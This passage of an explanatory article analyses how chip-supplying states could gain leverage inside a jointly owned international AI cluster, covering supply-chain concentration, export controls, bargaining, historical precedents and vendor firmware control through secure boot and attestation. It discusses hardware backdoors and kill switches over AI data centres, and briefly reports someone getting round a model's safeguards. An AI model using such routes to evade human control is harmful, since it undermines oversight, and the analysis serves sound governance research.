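# Chip supply dependence and hardware backdoors in a jointly owned AI cluster

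## What a joint AI cluster would be and who would supply it

A joint AI cluster is a group of computers that several states own and govern together, built to train and run the most capable artificial intelligence models. The states pool money and sites in a joint project and divide the votes by an agreed formula. Companies supply the machines. Most of the computing is done by accelerators, which are chips specialised for training and running AI models, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American firm Nvidia or the tensor processing units (TPUs) of Google. Few firms can design such chips, fewer can make them, and each firm is subject to the law of some state. If that state also belongs to the project, it is a supplying member, which votes like the other members but also has power over the hardware that they lack.

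No such cluster exists, so any claim about a supplying member's power inside one rests on indirect evidence: written proposals, hardware security research, export control practice, and older joint ventures between states. Today's big clusters belong to companies. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

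### Two designs for a joint project

William MacAskill is a philosopher at Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. His *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out an unusually concrete design, which he calls "Intelsat for AGI". He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. He presents the note as work in progress and feels sure that many of the specifics are wrong, but includes them so that others can criticize them.

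The project would have nine founding members. Five are the "Five Eyes" countries, which already share intelligence: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, included because chipmaking depends on them, which gives them what MacAskill calls "hard power". Chipmaking depends even more on Taiwan, but MacAskill leaves it out as a founder to make Chinese participation more likely. Both Taiwan and China could join later. Members would invest in the project, share its profits and stop training frontier models on their own. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, a member would need the project's approval to train a model using more than 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations. Private AI developers would build the project's models under contract. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half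 in the other founding countries.

Each country's voting power would depend on its share of the equity. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that follow the project's rules, and later members could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Companies could also buy in, but without a vote. Most questions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders.

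That second condition matters a good deal to the suppliers. It requires six of the nine founders to agree, so any four can block a major decision, and exactly four founders have seats because of their chip industries. But the draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix keeps only the two-thirds vote and doesn't include a separate count of founders. The four supplier states share 15% of the equity with four other states, so they couldn't block anything by themselves. The treaty's list of major decisions also omits the choice of hardware. As drafted, the United States could therefore pick the project's chips, and the terms of their purchase, by simple majority.

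The name comes from the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (Intelsat), which the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to own and run a worldwide satellite network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee that its share would not fall below 50.5%. For fourteen kinds of important decision it also needed 12.5% of the votes from other members, and under the permanent agreements of 1973 it accepted a 40% cap on its own share. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but dropped the idea because their technology was not good enough. Forethought notes that the United States relies on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites. Intelsat is decent evidence that states will accept weighted votes in return for a share in the technology,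 but it is much weaker evidence about a project in which the junior partners make the parts.

A different design gives the allies no votes. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a US-led partnership with the United Kingdom, European NATO allies, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia, and with companies such as Nvidia. It is modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies pay in at one of three tiers and receive technology and contracts to match. The clusters would be in the United States, protected by American security agencies. Belfield thinks the United States is unlikely to accept formal voting, since every voting scheme risks gridlock or the United States being outvoted, so he expects it to consult the others and then decide. The allies would keep the right to object and the right to leave. If Canada left, it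 would take back its money and researchers. Taiwan or the Netherlands could also cut off the chip supply, so the ally with the weakest formal position might have the most power in practice.

### The path of one accelerator

Belfield compares the AI supply chain with that of nuclear goods, the usual model for controlling a dangerous technology through its supply chain. Each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member states export nuclear technology, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

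Engineers write code that describes what an accelerator should do, and design software turns that code into a layout of many billions of transistors and checks it for faults. Three vendors dominate the market for this software: Synopsys and Cadence, which are American, and Siemens EDA, which is German-owned and headquartered in the United States.

Chip design is also an American business, and for now mostly Nvidia's. 聯合新聞網's *2027年高階AI加速器突破2500萬顆 ASIC出貨首超GPU*, a report on the website of Taiwan's United Daily News, gives forecasts by the Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES of each company's accelerator shipments and growth rate for 2027. Those figures imply a 2026 market of about 15.8 million high-end accelerators, of which Nvidia supplies about 49%, Google 22%, Amazon 9% and China's Huawei 8%. Because chips differ a lot in computing power, these shares of shipments are only a rough guide to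 shares of total computing power.

Nvidia's lead is shrinking. 聯合新聞網's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追* reports that in December DIGITIMES cut its forecast of Nvidia's 2027 share of the AI accelerator market to 33.1%, with Google close behind. Epoch AI estimates that Google already held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its own TPUs. A joint project might soon have a real choice between chip designers, but Nvidia, Google and Amazon, with about 80% of the 2026 market between them, are all subject to American law.

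The layout then goes to a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs. Foundries print circuits onto silicon discs, called wafers, using lithography machines that project the pattern in light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells machines that produce it. Germany's Zeiss makes the mirrors inside those machines, and Japanese firms supply much of the light-sensitive coating and many of the blank wafers, which partly explains the German and Japanese seats in MacAskill's plan.

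Fabrication is the most concentrated step in the supply chain after ASML's. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) took a record 72.5% of contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), which cites the market research firm TrendForce. The next largest shares were 5.9% for South Korea's Samsung, 5.4% for China's SMIC, 3.9% for Taiwan's UMC and 3.2% for the American GlobalFoundries, according to the Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).

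The 72.5% figure understates the dependence on TSMC because it includes cheaper, older kinds of chip, such as those used in televisions. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, puts TSMC's share of the most advanced chips at roughly 90%. A DIGITIMES forecast for 2027, reported in 聯合新聞網, breaks down high-end accelerators by manufacturing process. TSMC's 3-nanometre process (the figure is a label for a generation of technology) accounts for 75.4% and SMIC's best process for 14.1%, while the 2- and 4-nanometre generations make up nearly all the rest. Samsung and Intel do not appear in the breakdown. For now, a project that wants frontier chips and will not buy Chinese ones has to rely on TSMC to make them.

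TSMC's production is slowly spreading to the United States. Its first factory in Arizona now makes 4-nanometre chips, and CNAS reports plans for five more there as part of a $165 billion investment. A Taiwanese company's factory on American soil is subject to both governments, which makes its "home state" harder to define.

An accelerator also needs memory next to its processor, or the processor sits idle waiting for data. This is usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks several memory chips on top of one another. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives the shares of HBM revenue for the second quarter of 2026 as 50% for SK hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for Micron (rounding takes the total to 101%). *Samsung strengthens its position in the HBM market in Q2 2026* (Shaik, 2026) attributes the Samsung figure to the market tracker Counterpoint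 Research. SK hynix and Samsung are South Korean, and Micron is American. Competition is fierce, since SK hynix had 58% only a quarter earlier, but South Korea's combined share stayed at around four fifths.

The Chinese firm ChangXin (CXMT) took 9% of ordinary memory revenue in the third quarter, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). Counterpoint expects that share to shrink as the Korean firms begin to ship the newest generation of HBM.

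The next step, advanced packaging, joins the processor and the memory stacks on a common base so that data can move between them fast enough. The dominant method is TSMC's Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS), which CNAS finds in nearly every major AI chip. TSMC therefore often packages the same processors it fabricates, and a rival foundry that could match its transistors would still need a comparable packaging method.

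The finished accelerator goes onto a circuit board, the board into a server, and the servers into a rack with cables, power supplies and cooling. More companies work at this stage than at any other, most of them Taiwanese, and several may share the work on one system. According to DIGITIMES analysts in 聯合新聞網, Inventec will make the processor modules for AMD's 2027 rack system, Helios, and Wistron will make all of the GPU modules. Inventec and Wiwynn will split the motherboards, and Wiwynn and the American firm Sanmina will assemble the complete racks. Google relies mainly on Celestica, based in Toronto. Foxconn, the largest Taiwanese assembler, should start supplying Google in late 2027 and make no more than a tenth of Google's complete servers for that year.

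This stage is not entirely easy to replace, even with this many firms. TrendForce, in 聯合新聞網's *集邦：明年AI ASIC出貨動能超越 GPU AI伺服器看增三成*, lists slow rack assembly among the things that hold back shipments, along with shortages of packaging, HBM and the base layers under the chips. Having many firms is also a security concern, because more people handle the board.

The last component is firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages a chip or board. It comes with the hardware, so it has no separate market share. The accelerator's designer normally writes its firmware, while other suppliers provide the firmware for the small management chips elsewhere on the server. Unlike everything else in the rack, firmware keeps changing after delivery because vendors update it to fix faults.

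If we regroup all this by state and set it beside the two designs, votes and supply turn out to match badly.

| Home state | What its firms supply | In MacAskill's design | In Belfield's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Most design software, about 80% of accelerator designs, 18% of HBM | Founder, 52% of equity | Decides |
| Taiwan | About 90% of the most advanced chips, most packaging, much of the assembly | No founding seat | Consulted |
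| South Korea | About 80% of HBM, a distant second foundry | Founder, part of a shared 15% | Consulted |
| Netherlands | All extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | Founder, part of a shared 15% | Consulted |
| Germany, Japan | Mirrors, coatings, wafers | Founders, part of a shared 15% | Consulted |
| China | About 8% of accelerators (Huawei), a separate chain around SMIC | May join later | Left out |

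The United States would be unusual in having influence through both votes and supply. It would have a majority of the votes, half or all of the sites, and the firms that design the chips and write their firmware. South Korea and the Netherlands would get most of their influence from supply, because their votes would hardly count in an ordinary decision.

### Owning a machine and controlling it

Legal ownership of the cluster determines who may use it, who pays for it, and who keeps the hardware if the project breaks up. It does not guarantee control, which is the practical ability to start a machine, decide what runs on it, repair it, or stop it. The owner of a lorry usually has both, because whoever has the lorry and its keys can drive it. But a modern accelerator may not start unless a company on another continent has approved its firmware, and no clause in the founding treaty can change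 how the chip behaves.

A supplying member can turn this gap between ownership and control into power by four routes.

The bluntest way for a state to use its place in the supply chain is to block or delay exports of chips, spare parts, or the machines that make them. Any state that controls a bottleneck in the chain can do this openly, and MacAskill lists this threat among the ways other countries might push the United States into a joint project. Machines already installed in the cluster keep running, but the project can't expand, and it can replace broken parts only while its stock lasts.

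A vendor that retains its signing keys keeps some control over machines the project already has. A signing key is a secret number that the vendor uses to approve firmware, the lowest layer of a chip's software, and a chip with secure boot runs only firmware signed with that key. Buyers know about this and mostly welcome it, because it also keeps criminals from installing their own firmware. But a joint project can own all its accelerators and still be unable to change or fix their firmware without the vendor, which for most accelerators on the market is a company subject to American law.

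A declared lock is a feature that can limit or stop a chip and that the buyer knows about, such as a licence check or an off switch. It need not favour the supplier. MacAskill wants the leaders of all founding states to have access to kill switches in the data centres, and each founder to hold part of the encrypted model weights, so that the United States could not simply take over the project. Whom a lock favours therefore depends largely on who holds the switch and whether the company that built it kept access to it.

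A hidden backdoor is a function that the buyer doesn't know about and that lets someone else observe, alter or disable the hardware. It could be in the firmware or the circuits. Backdoors have the most possible culprits, since a designer, a foundry or a board assembler might each have the opportunity to add one, as might an intelligence service with an insider at any of them. Members can negotiate treaty terms for deliveries, keys and declared locks, but not for a function they don't know exists, and an honest supplier will find it very hard to prove that its hardware has no backdoor.

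## Leverage from withholding chips

Refusing to deliver chips takes the least technical skill of these four routes. The installed machines keep running, so the members can still train anything they could have trained before the cutoff. But the cutoff is serious, more so than it would be for most machinery, because rival AI clusters grow so fast.

### What a frozen cluster loses

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) used data on about 500 machines and found that the performance of the leading ones grew by a factor of 2.5 a year from 2019 to 2025. Suppose the project's cluster matches its biggest rival's performance on the day deliveries stop, and the rival keeps growing at that rate. After t years the cluster will have 1/2.5<sup>t</sup> of the rival's performance, which is 40% after one year and 16% after two.

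A newer measurement by Epoch AI is higher, with the computing capacity of the largest single AI data centre growing 3.3 times a year since August 2024. At that rate, a frozen cluster's relative capacity would fall to 30% after one year and 9% after two. The estimate uses only ten data points, and when Epoch AI simulated its errors it got rates between 2.3 and 5.1, so the one-year figure could be anywhere from 20% to 43%.

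The smooth formula also leaves out timing, because the size of the largest cluster grows in jumps. Epoch AI measures sites in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022. It projected that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million H100 equivalents in July 2026 and that no site would be much larger before the second half of 2027. The largest site would then reach 2 million in October 2027 and 3.7 million by January 2028. A project that had matched Colossus 2 and then lost its supply would still own one of the largest clusters more than a year later, but by January 2028 its cluster would be only 30% of the size of the largest. A supplier that wants quick concessions therefore has to time its cutoff carefully, because members who have just finished an expansion can delay without falling far behind at first.

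A supplying member can also slow the project without refusing all sales. Pilz and colleagues split the 2.5-fold annual growth in computing performance into two equal factors: 1.6 times as many chips each year and 1.6 times as much performance per chip. If the member keeps selling last year's model but withholds the new one, it can truthfully say that it never missed a delivery, and the project can still grow 1.6 times a year by adding chips. Compared with a rival that starts at the same size and grows 2.5 times a year, the project would have 64% of the computing performance after one year and 41% after two.

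Breakage matters much less than growth. If 5% of the accelerators failed each year and nobody replaced them, the frozen cluster would be at 38% after one year instead of 40%. The exception is a part that many chips share, such as a network switch or a cooling pump, because one missing pump can idle a whole rack of working accelerators.

The argument that withholding chips gives a supplier leverage assumes that somebody else's cluster keeps growing. In MacAskill's plan for Forethought, the members stop frontier training outside the project, and the project pays for training runs 3 or 10 times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. If every member keeps that promise, the only rivals are outsiders. If the project stopped growing with a tenfold lead, outsiders growing 2.5 times a year would take two and a half years to catch up. With a threefold lead, they would take about 14 months. Withholding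 chips would then slow every member, including the supplier, which would have nowhere else to do frontier training.

The supplier gains more from withholding chips if it can send them to a national project. Suppose the joint cluster and the supplier's national cluster both have size 1 and were both due to grow to 2.5 this year. If the supplier diverts the joint project's 1.5 units, its own cluster grows to 4 and the joint cluster ends the year at 25% of that size. A ban on frontier training doesn't prevent this hoarding, because companies also buy accelerators to run finished models for customers, and the same chips can train new models. Epoch AI thinks that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the frontier labs. A supplying member could therefore stockpile chips for years without breaking the treaty, and break it only once it had enough.

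### Why the 2026 shortage makes refusal cheap

Withholding chips gives a seller the most leverage when the buyer can't get them elsewhere and plenty of other customers want them. Both have been true in 2026. According to CNAS, TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand for its advanced processes was about three times what the company could make. TSMC has since run its 3-nanometre lines near or above their planned capacity, partly by delaying maintenance. Customers have booked its 2-nanometre capacity through 2028 and all the capacity of a planned fourth Arizona factory on which work hasn't begun. Nvidia and Broadcom reportedly asked for more capacity and received none.

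A government that blocks an export normally costs its own company a sale, but CNAS reports that Nvidia had other buyers when regulatory uncertainty held up sales of its H200 chip to China in March 2026. Nvidia moved the TSMC capacity to its newer Vera Rubin chips, which OpenAI, Google and other American companies had already ordered. If a joint project lost its place in the queue, its chips would probably go to other buyers within weeks.

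When chips are scarce, a supplying member could also quietly encourage its companies to serve the project last and blame the shortage, and the other members would struggle to prove that this was deliberate. A new project might be served last even without any political decision, since TSMC holds capacity for customers with long records of steady demand, such as Apple, even when others would pay more.

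This extra leverage is temporary. New factories take two to four years to build, and TSMC's chief executive doesn't expect supply to meet demand before 2027. The head of SK hynix has said that the memory shortage could continue until 2030. Demand exceeds supply even though, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

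### What a refusal is worth in a negotiation

A supplier usually gains more from the threat of a refusal than from carrying it out. The standard tool for estimating how much is the bargaining model that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. Two parties can create some value V together. If they fail to agree, each falls back on what it can get alone, which is d<sub>S</sub> for the supplier and d<sub>O</sub> for the others. Nash showed that, under a few plausible axioms, they'll choose the split that makes the product of their gains over these fallbacks as large as possible. When they can divide the value freely, each side gets its fallback plus half of the surplus:

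supplier's share = d<sub>S</sub> + (V − d<sub>S</sub> − d<sub>O</sub>) / 2

Suppose a joint project is worth 100. The chip supplier could earn 40 from a national programme instead, and the others, who have money and researchers but no chips, could earn 10 without the supplier. If the supplier takes x, it gains x − 40 and the others gain 90 − x. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of these gains, which puts x halfway between 40 and 90, so the supplier gets 65 and the others get 35. If the others find a partial substitute that raises their fallback to 30, the surplus over the two fallbacks shrinks from 50 to 30 and the supplier gets 55. The others gain 10 even though they never use the substitute.

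Each point added to the supplier's fallback also raises its share by half a point. If the supplier can divert the project's chips to its own cluster and raise its fallback from 40 to 50, its share rises from 65 to 70. This is the strongest argument for enforcing the ban on outside training, because the ban lowers the supplier's fallback without anyone having to build a factory.

The formula doesn't include votes, which settle what the project does only while everyone is cooperating. The fallbacks determine what happens if someone stops. A supplier that loses a vote on when to release a model, for example, can make its next delivery depend on a second vote. The other owners then have to decide whether keeping the original decision matters more to them than getting the chips.

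The numbers are made up, and the model assumes that both sides know each other's fallbacks, that any deal will hold, and that both can wait equally long. The last assumption overstates the buyers' bargaining power. A frozen cluster loses more than half its relative size in a year while the supplier sells its chips elsewhere, so the buyers are in more of a hurry, and in bargaining models the less patient side gets less. If the supplier took 70% of the surplus instead of half, its share in the first example would be 75. Real projects also have more than two parties, and some of the buyers may be suppliers too.

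### The laws that let a state refuse

To use this leverage, a government must be able to stop a private company's sale. The United States has the broadest powers to do so. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which require a licence for certain goods depending on their destination, user and purpose. BIS has required licences to send the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and extended the requirement to dozens of other countries a year later.

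The foreign direct product rule applies the same controls to goods that never enter the United States. A chip made in Taiwan by a Taiwanese company falls under American law if the factory made it with listed American software or equipment and the rule covers both the chip and its destination or buyer. Nearly every advanced chip meets the first condition, because foundries depend on American design software and on machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. In 2020 the United States used a version of the rule against Huawei, and within about four months TSMC stopped shipping to the company, then one of its largest customers.

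Most of the likely members of a joint project are currently outside these controls. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, but it exempted 18 close partners, including all eight countries that MacAskill pairs with the United States as founders. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May. To cut off the project, the United States would therefore have to write a new rule or apply an existing one, and it can act quickly. In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia by letter that the H20, a chip designed to comply with the existing rules for China, now needed a licence, and the administration reversed the decision three months later.

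The Netherlands controls exports of ASML's machines through licences. In 2019, after American lobbying, the Dutch government let a licence to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China expire, and China has still not received such a machine. Since September 2023, the Dutch government has also required licences for the more advanced of ASML's previous type of machine. Japan added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to its export control list in 2023. South Korea requires companies to get government approval before taking certain memory technologies abroad.

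Taiwan restricts where TSMC can make its most advanced chips. In late 2025, Taiwanese officials described an "N-2" rule, under which TSMC's overseas factories may use only processes at least two generations older than its newest in Taiwan. This keeps the newest production on the island, so a project that wants the best chips must import them from Taiwan even if TSMC builds more factories in Arizona. Taiwan is also willing to restrict chip exports for political reasons. In September 2025, it restricted chip sales to South Africa, which had tried to move Taiwan's representative office out of the capital, and suspended the restrictions two days later when South Africa asked for talks.

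### Five suppliers compared

The states differ in how precisely they can target the joint cluster. Nvidia and Google know which customer will receive each accelerator, so the United States can block deliveries to one cluster and leave the rest of the market alone. Taiwan can be nearly as selective, because its companies also assemble many of the finished servers. But TSMC uses Dutch lithography machines to make chips for all its customers. If the Netherlands stopped shipping machines to TSMC to punish the joint project, it would also harm Apple, its own economy and any member that had taken its side.

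How soon a cutoff takes effect also depends on what is withheld. Blocking accelerators affects the next delivery. Withholding a lithography machine reduces output only after the factory waiting for it would have opened, which may be years away. The effect of withholding light-sensitive coatings falls between the two, because they spoil within months and factories can't store much.

| State | What it could withhold | When the project would feel it | What it would risk |
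|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Accelerators, design software, foreign chips made with American tools | Next delivery | Retaliation by the states that make its chips |
| Taiwan | Processors, packaging, servers | Within months | American protection, most of TSMC's revenue |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Within months | American protection, customers lost to Micron |
| Japan | Coatings, blank wafers, some tools | Months, as factories use up stock | American protection, customers who learn to make their own |
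| Netherlands | Lithography machines and their servicing | Years for new machines, sooner for servicing | American parts that ASML needs |

Taiwan could hardly use its chip supply as leverage against the United States, even though it has the strongest position of the five on paper. It makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, and no member could replace them for years. But the United States sells Taiwan most of its weapons and is the only country likely to help defend it against China, although it has not promised to do so. North American customers also provide roughly three quarters of TSMC's revenue. Taiwan's fallback in Nash's formula is therefore very poor. If it were 5 and the others' fallback were 10, Taiwan would get 47.5 out of 100, well below the 65 that the supplier gets in the first example.

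The United States also wants to reduce its dependence. In 2025 its commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, proposed that half of the chips America uses be made domestically. Taiwan's government refused, in part because many Taiwanese see the island's chip factories as a reason for others to defend it.

South Korea and Japan have firmer protection because both have defence treaties with the United States, but the treaties also give them as much to lose. South Korea's companies are also exposed to American law in their own factories. In *Transmitting Weaponized Interdependence*, Bai studies how measures meant to constrain China are passed on to the South Korean chip industry. For example, Samsung and SK hynix run large memory plants in China that need American permission to bring in new equipment. In 2025 the United States replaced their open-ended permissions with annual ones.

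ASML has a similar weakness. Its extreme ultraviolet machines use a light source that its subsidiary Cymer develops in San Diego, so the Netherlands can't count on being able to act independently in a dispute with the United States.

That leaves the United States as the only supplier that can choose its target precisely, act quickly and rely on its own army. But Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* points out that American dominance in AI chips depends on foreign manufacturers and on single suppliers of equipment and materials in Asia and Europe. If Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands acted together, they could stop American chip production. MacAskill notes that such a threat needn't be very credible if the demand is modest. Each of the four would be tempted to let the others take the risk, though.

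### Weaponized interdependence

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, argue that global networks tend to concentrate most traffic in a few hubs, and that a state with authority over a hub can exploit it by watching what passes through (the panopticon effect) or by shutting others out (the chokepoint effect). Their two main cases are the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as the use of a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage, a definition that suits a joint project even better.

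An export licence creates a small panopticon effect as well as a chokepoint effect. To get a licence, the project would have to say how many chips it wants, where it will put them and what it will use them for. The licensing state would learn the project's expansion plans before some members had voted on them.

The theory also explains why having a hub isn't enough. Farrell and Newman chose cases that differed in how far American jurisdiction extended and in whether the United States had the institutions to act. By those criteria, the Netherlands has an ideal hub and a working licence system, but it used them against China only after years of American pressure.

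Some critics doubt that the theory carries over from data to goods. A bank that loses access to SWIFT is cut off at once, but a chip company has stockpiles, can redesign its product and may find another supplier. Scholars of global value chains therefore prefer to ask whether a task can go on without an input, and for how long. Cutting Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, for example, worked for about three years and helped to create a competitor. The loss nearly destroyed Huawei's phone business, but in 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC, and it now supplies about 8% of high-end accelerators.

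In *Cross-Network Weaponization in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, Beaumier and Cartwright (2024) map the supply chain as four connected networks rather than one, including design, raw materials and manufacturing equipment. They find that a state's position in one network can make it vulnerable in another. The United States is a hub for design but depends on other countries for raw materials, which became important in 2025. An essay from the Cato Institute goes further, arguing that the whole fear of malevolent interdependence is overdone.

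That last criticism is too strong for AI chips, where substitutes take years to develop and rivals double in size within months. The more relevant doubt is whether a theory about coercing adversaries applies to partners, who expect to need each other again. The historical record suggests that it does, although partners use less violence and rely more on administrative measures.

### Suppliers who tried it

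The closest precedent comes from Intelsat. In 1967 France and West Germany, both members, agreed to build two communications satellites called Symphonie. Europe's rocket, Europa, kept failing, so they had to ask the United States to launch them. The United States agreed on condition that the satellites be experimental and carry no commercial traffic that would compete with Intelsat. According to Forethought, the permanent agreements of 1973 included a procedure for setting up separate systems, but Symphonie still flew as an experiment, on American rockets, in 1974 and 1975.

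The United States used its control of a scarce input to limit what two other Intelsat members could do with hardware they had designed, paid for and owned. This power did not come from its votes in Intelsat. In 1973 European governments approved a new rocket, Ariane, which first flew in December 1979 and carried about half of the world's commercial satellites by the late 1980s. Symphonie wasn't the only cause, since France had wanted its own launcher anyway, but it was the example French officials liked to cite. The United States had this leverage for about ten years and then lost it permanently. A chip supplier might happily accept the same outcome, because ten years is a long time in AI.

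Japan tried something similar in July 2019, during a dispute with South Korea over wartime forced labour. It ended the simplified licensing of three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed, including a coating for extreme ultraviolet lithography, so companies had to apply for each shipment. South Korea's factories kept running on stocks and supplies from elsewhere, its government paid domestic firms to develop replacements, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023 without having won the dispute. Both countries are founders in MacAskill's plan. Their dispute had nothing to do with chips, which suggests that a joint project could lose deliveries over matters its treaty doesn't cover.

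The dispute over Nexperia shows how fast such a quarrel can escalate. The company, based in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes simple chips that cost a few cents each and go into nearly every car. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government, worried that Wingtech was moving technology and production to China, used a 1952 emergency law to take the power to block the company's decisions. Four days later China banned exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packages most of its chips. Nexperia's Dutch side then stopped sending silicon wafers to Dongguan. Honda cut production in North America within weeks, and other carmakers warned they would follow.

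Neither half of Nexperia could make finished chips without the other, so either government could do damage but not win the dispute. China allowed civilian exports again in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order. Wingtech owned Nexperia throughout but controlled little of it. An accelerator is far more complicated than a Nexperia chip, but it also needs cheap parts, and a project that plans only for its supply of processors could run short of power regulators.

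The clearest example of successful withholding is China's restriction of exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and in some chipmaking equipment. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets made from them. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week in May because it had run out of magnets. On 9 October China announced a much wider system closely modelled on the American foreign direct product rule. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence for products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value, and China would have judged applications involving advanced chips case by case.

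Three weeks later President Trump and President Xi agreed to a truce. China suspended the October rules for a year, and the United States suspended a new rule that extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted firm. China had never put its October rules into effect, so the threat alone won a concession, as Nash's model would predict. Rhodium Group expects China to use its control of critical inputs again if the United States tightens controls on chips. A joint project would be exposed to this even if China never joined, because a state outside the treaty can cut off inputs that factories in a member state need.

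American policy in 2026 has been friendlier to allies than to China, but it hasn't been consistently strict towards China. CNAS describes programmes to export American AI hardware to partner countries and coordinate allied investment in supply chains. BIS also permits some H200 sales to China if the exporter certifies that they don't take capacity from American customers. CNAS doubts that any company could credibly promise this while all these chips are made in the same factories. Smuggling weakens the remaining controls. Epoch AI compared trade records for 2024 and 2025 and found that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving. Even so, Rhodium Group judges that the controls keep China's AI computing power well below America's.

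Rhodium Group reports that Anthropic abruptly suspended Fable 5, a widely available model, under export controls a few days after its launch because someone had found a way around its safeguards. The shutdown affected all users, including those in allied countries, and strengthened the argument abroad for open models that nobody can switch off. A joint project's founding treaty might have to last for decades (MacAskill's draft allows its interim arrangements to run until 2045), but the United States introduced and then rescinded a worldwide licensing system for chips in the first half of 2025 alone.

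Deals in the Persian Gulf show what the United States asks for when it controls the chips and its partner has the money. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) examines four such deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. In the first, the Emirati company G42 agreed to follow American export law and exclude Chinese customers, and it separately removed its Huawei equipment. The United States then approved chips for the part of G42's data centres that Microsoft operates. A later preliminary agreement would reportedly allow up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year into the Emirates, with 400,000 going to American companies. Chavez expects the licences to ban Chinese technology and staff and to require activity logs, audits and access for American inspectors.

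Hardly any of the US demands on the Emirates concern price. The United States used its control over future deliveries to decide who may operate the machines and who may inspect them. Because the Emirates will want more chips next year, the United States can keep making demands after the first chips are installed. A founding member of a joint project could probably get better terms, since the Emirates are neither a treaty ally nor a co-owner with votes.

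## Control that the vendor keeps through firmware and attestation

After installation, a joint project's chips still depend on their designer, which approves new firmware and can vouch for each chip to others. Nvidia is a convenient example because it documents its data-centre GPUs in some detail, especially the Hopper generation (which includes the H100) and its successor, Blackwell.

### Secure boot

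With secure boot, a GPU checks the digital signature on each piece of firmware before running it. Nvidia first puts the firmware file through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short number h that changes completely if anyone alters a single bit. It then combines h with its secret signing key d to make the signature s. The chip reverses the calculation with a public key, which consists of two numbers e and N:

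Nvidia, once per firmware version: s = h<sup>d</sup> mod N

The chip, at every start: h = s<sup>e</sup> mod N

Here "mod N" means the remainder after division by N, and the formulas omit padding that real systems add to h. The chip also hashes the file and runs the firmware only if the two values of h match. The values e and N can be public because working out d from them requires factoring N, and no existing computer can factor the 3,072-bit numbers Nvidia uses.

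In the Linux kernel documentation, *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes how Hopper and Blackwell GPUs boot. At power-on, a small security processor inside the GPU starts from its boot ROM, which is unchangeable code built into the chip at the factory. The server's driver then sends it the location of the next piece of firmware, with a hash, a public key and a signature. The security processor checks the signature and starts that firmware, which checks and loads the much larger program that manages the GPU. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, the whole chain depends on a key fused into the chip.

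None of these steps needs a network connection because the key is in the chip and the firmware is on the server's disk. If Nvidia stopped cooperating, the project's GPUs would still start with the firmware they already have.

### Attestation

Attestation shows someone outside the chip which firmware it is running, which secure boot doesn't do. The members of a joint project would have good reason to want this, because many of their machines would be in another member's territory. Attestation is also the basis of Confidential Computing, a mode in which the hardware encrypts and isolates data so that even the data centre's operator shouldn't be able to read it. A member sending secret model weights to a data centre in the United States could use attestation to check that the GPU receiving them is genuine and running in this mode.

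It works in four steps:

1. At manufacture, each H100 gets its own private key, burned into tiny fuses on the chip. Nvidia issues a certificate for the matching public key, as Edgeless Systems, a vendor of Confidential Computing software, explains.
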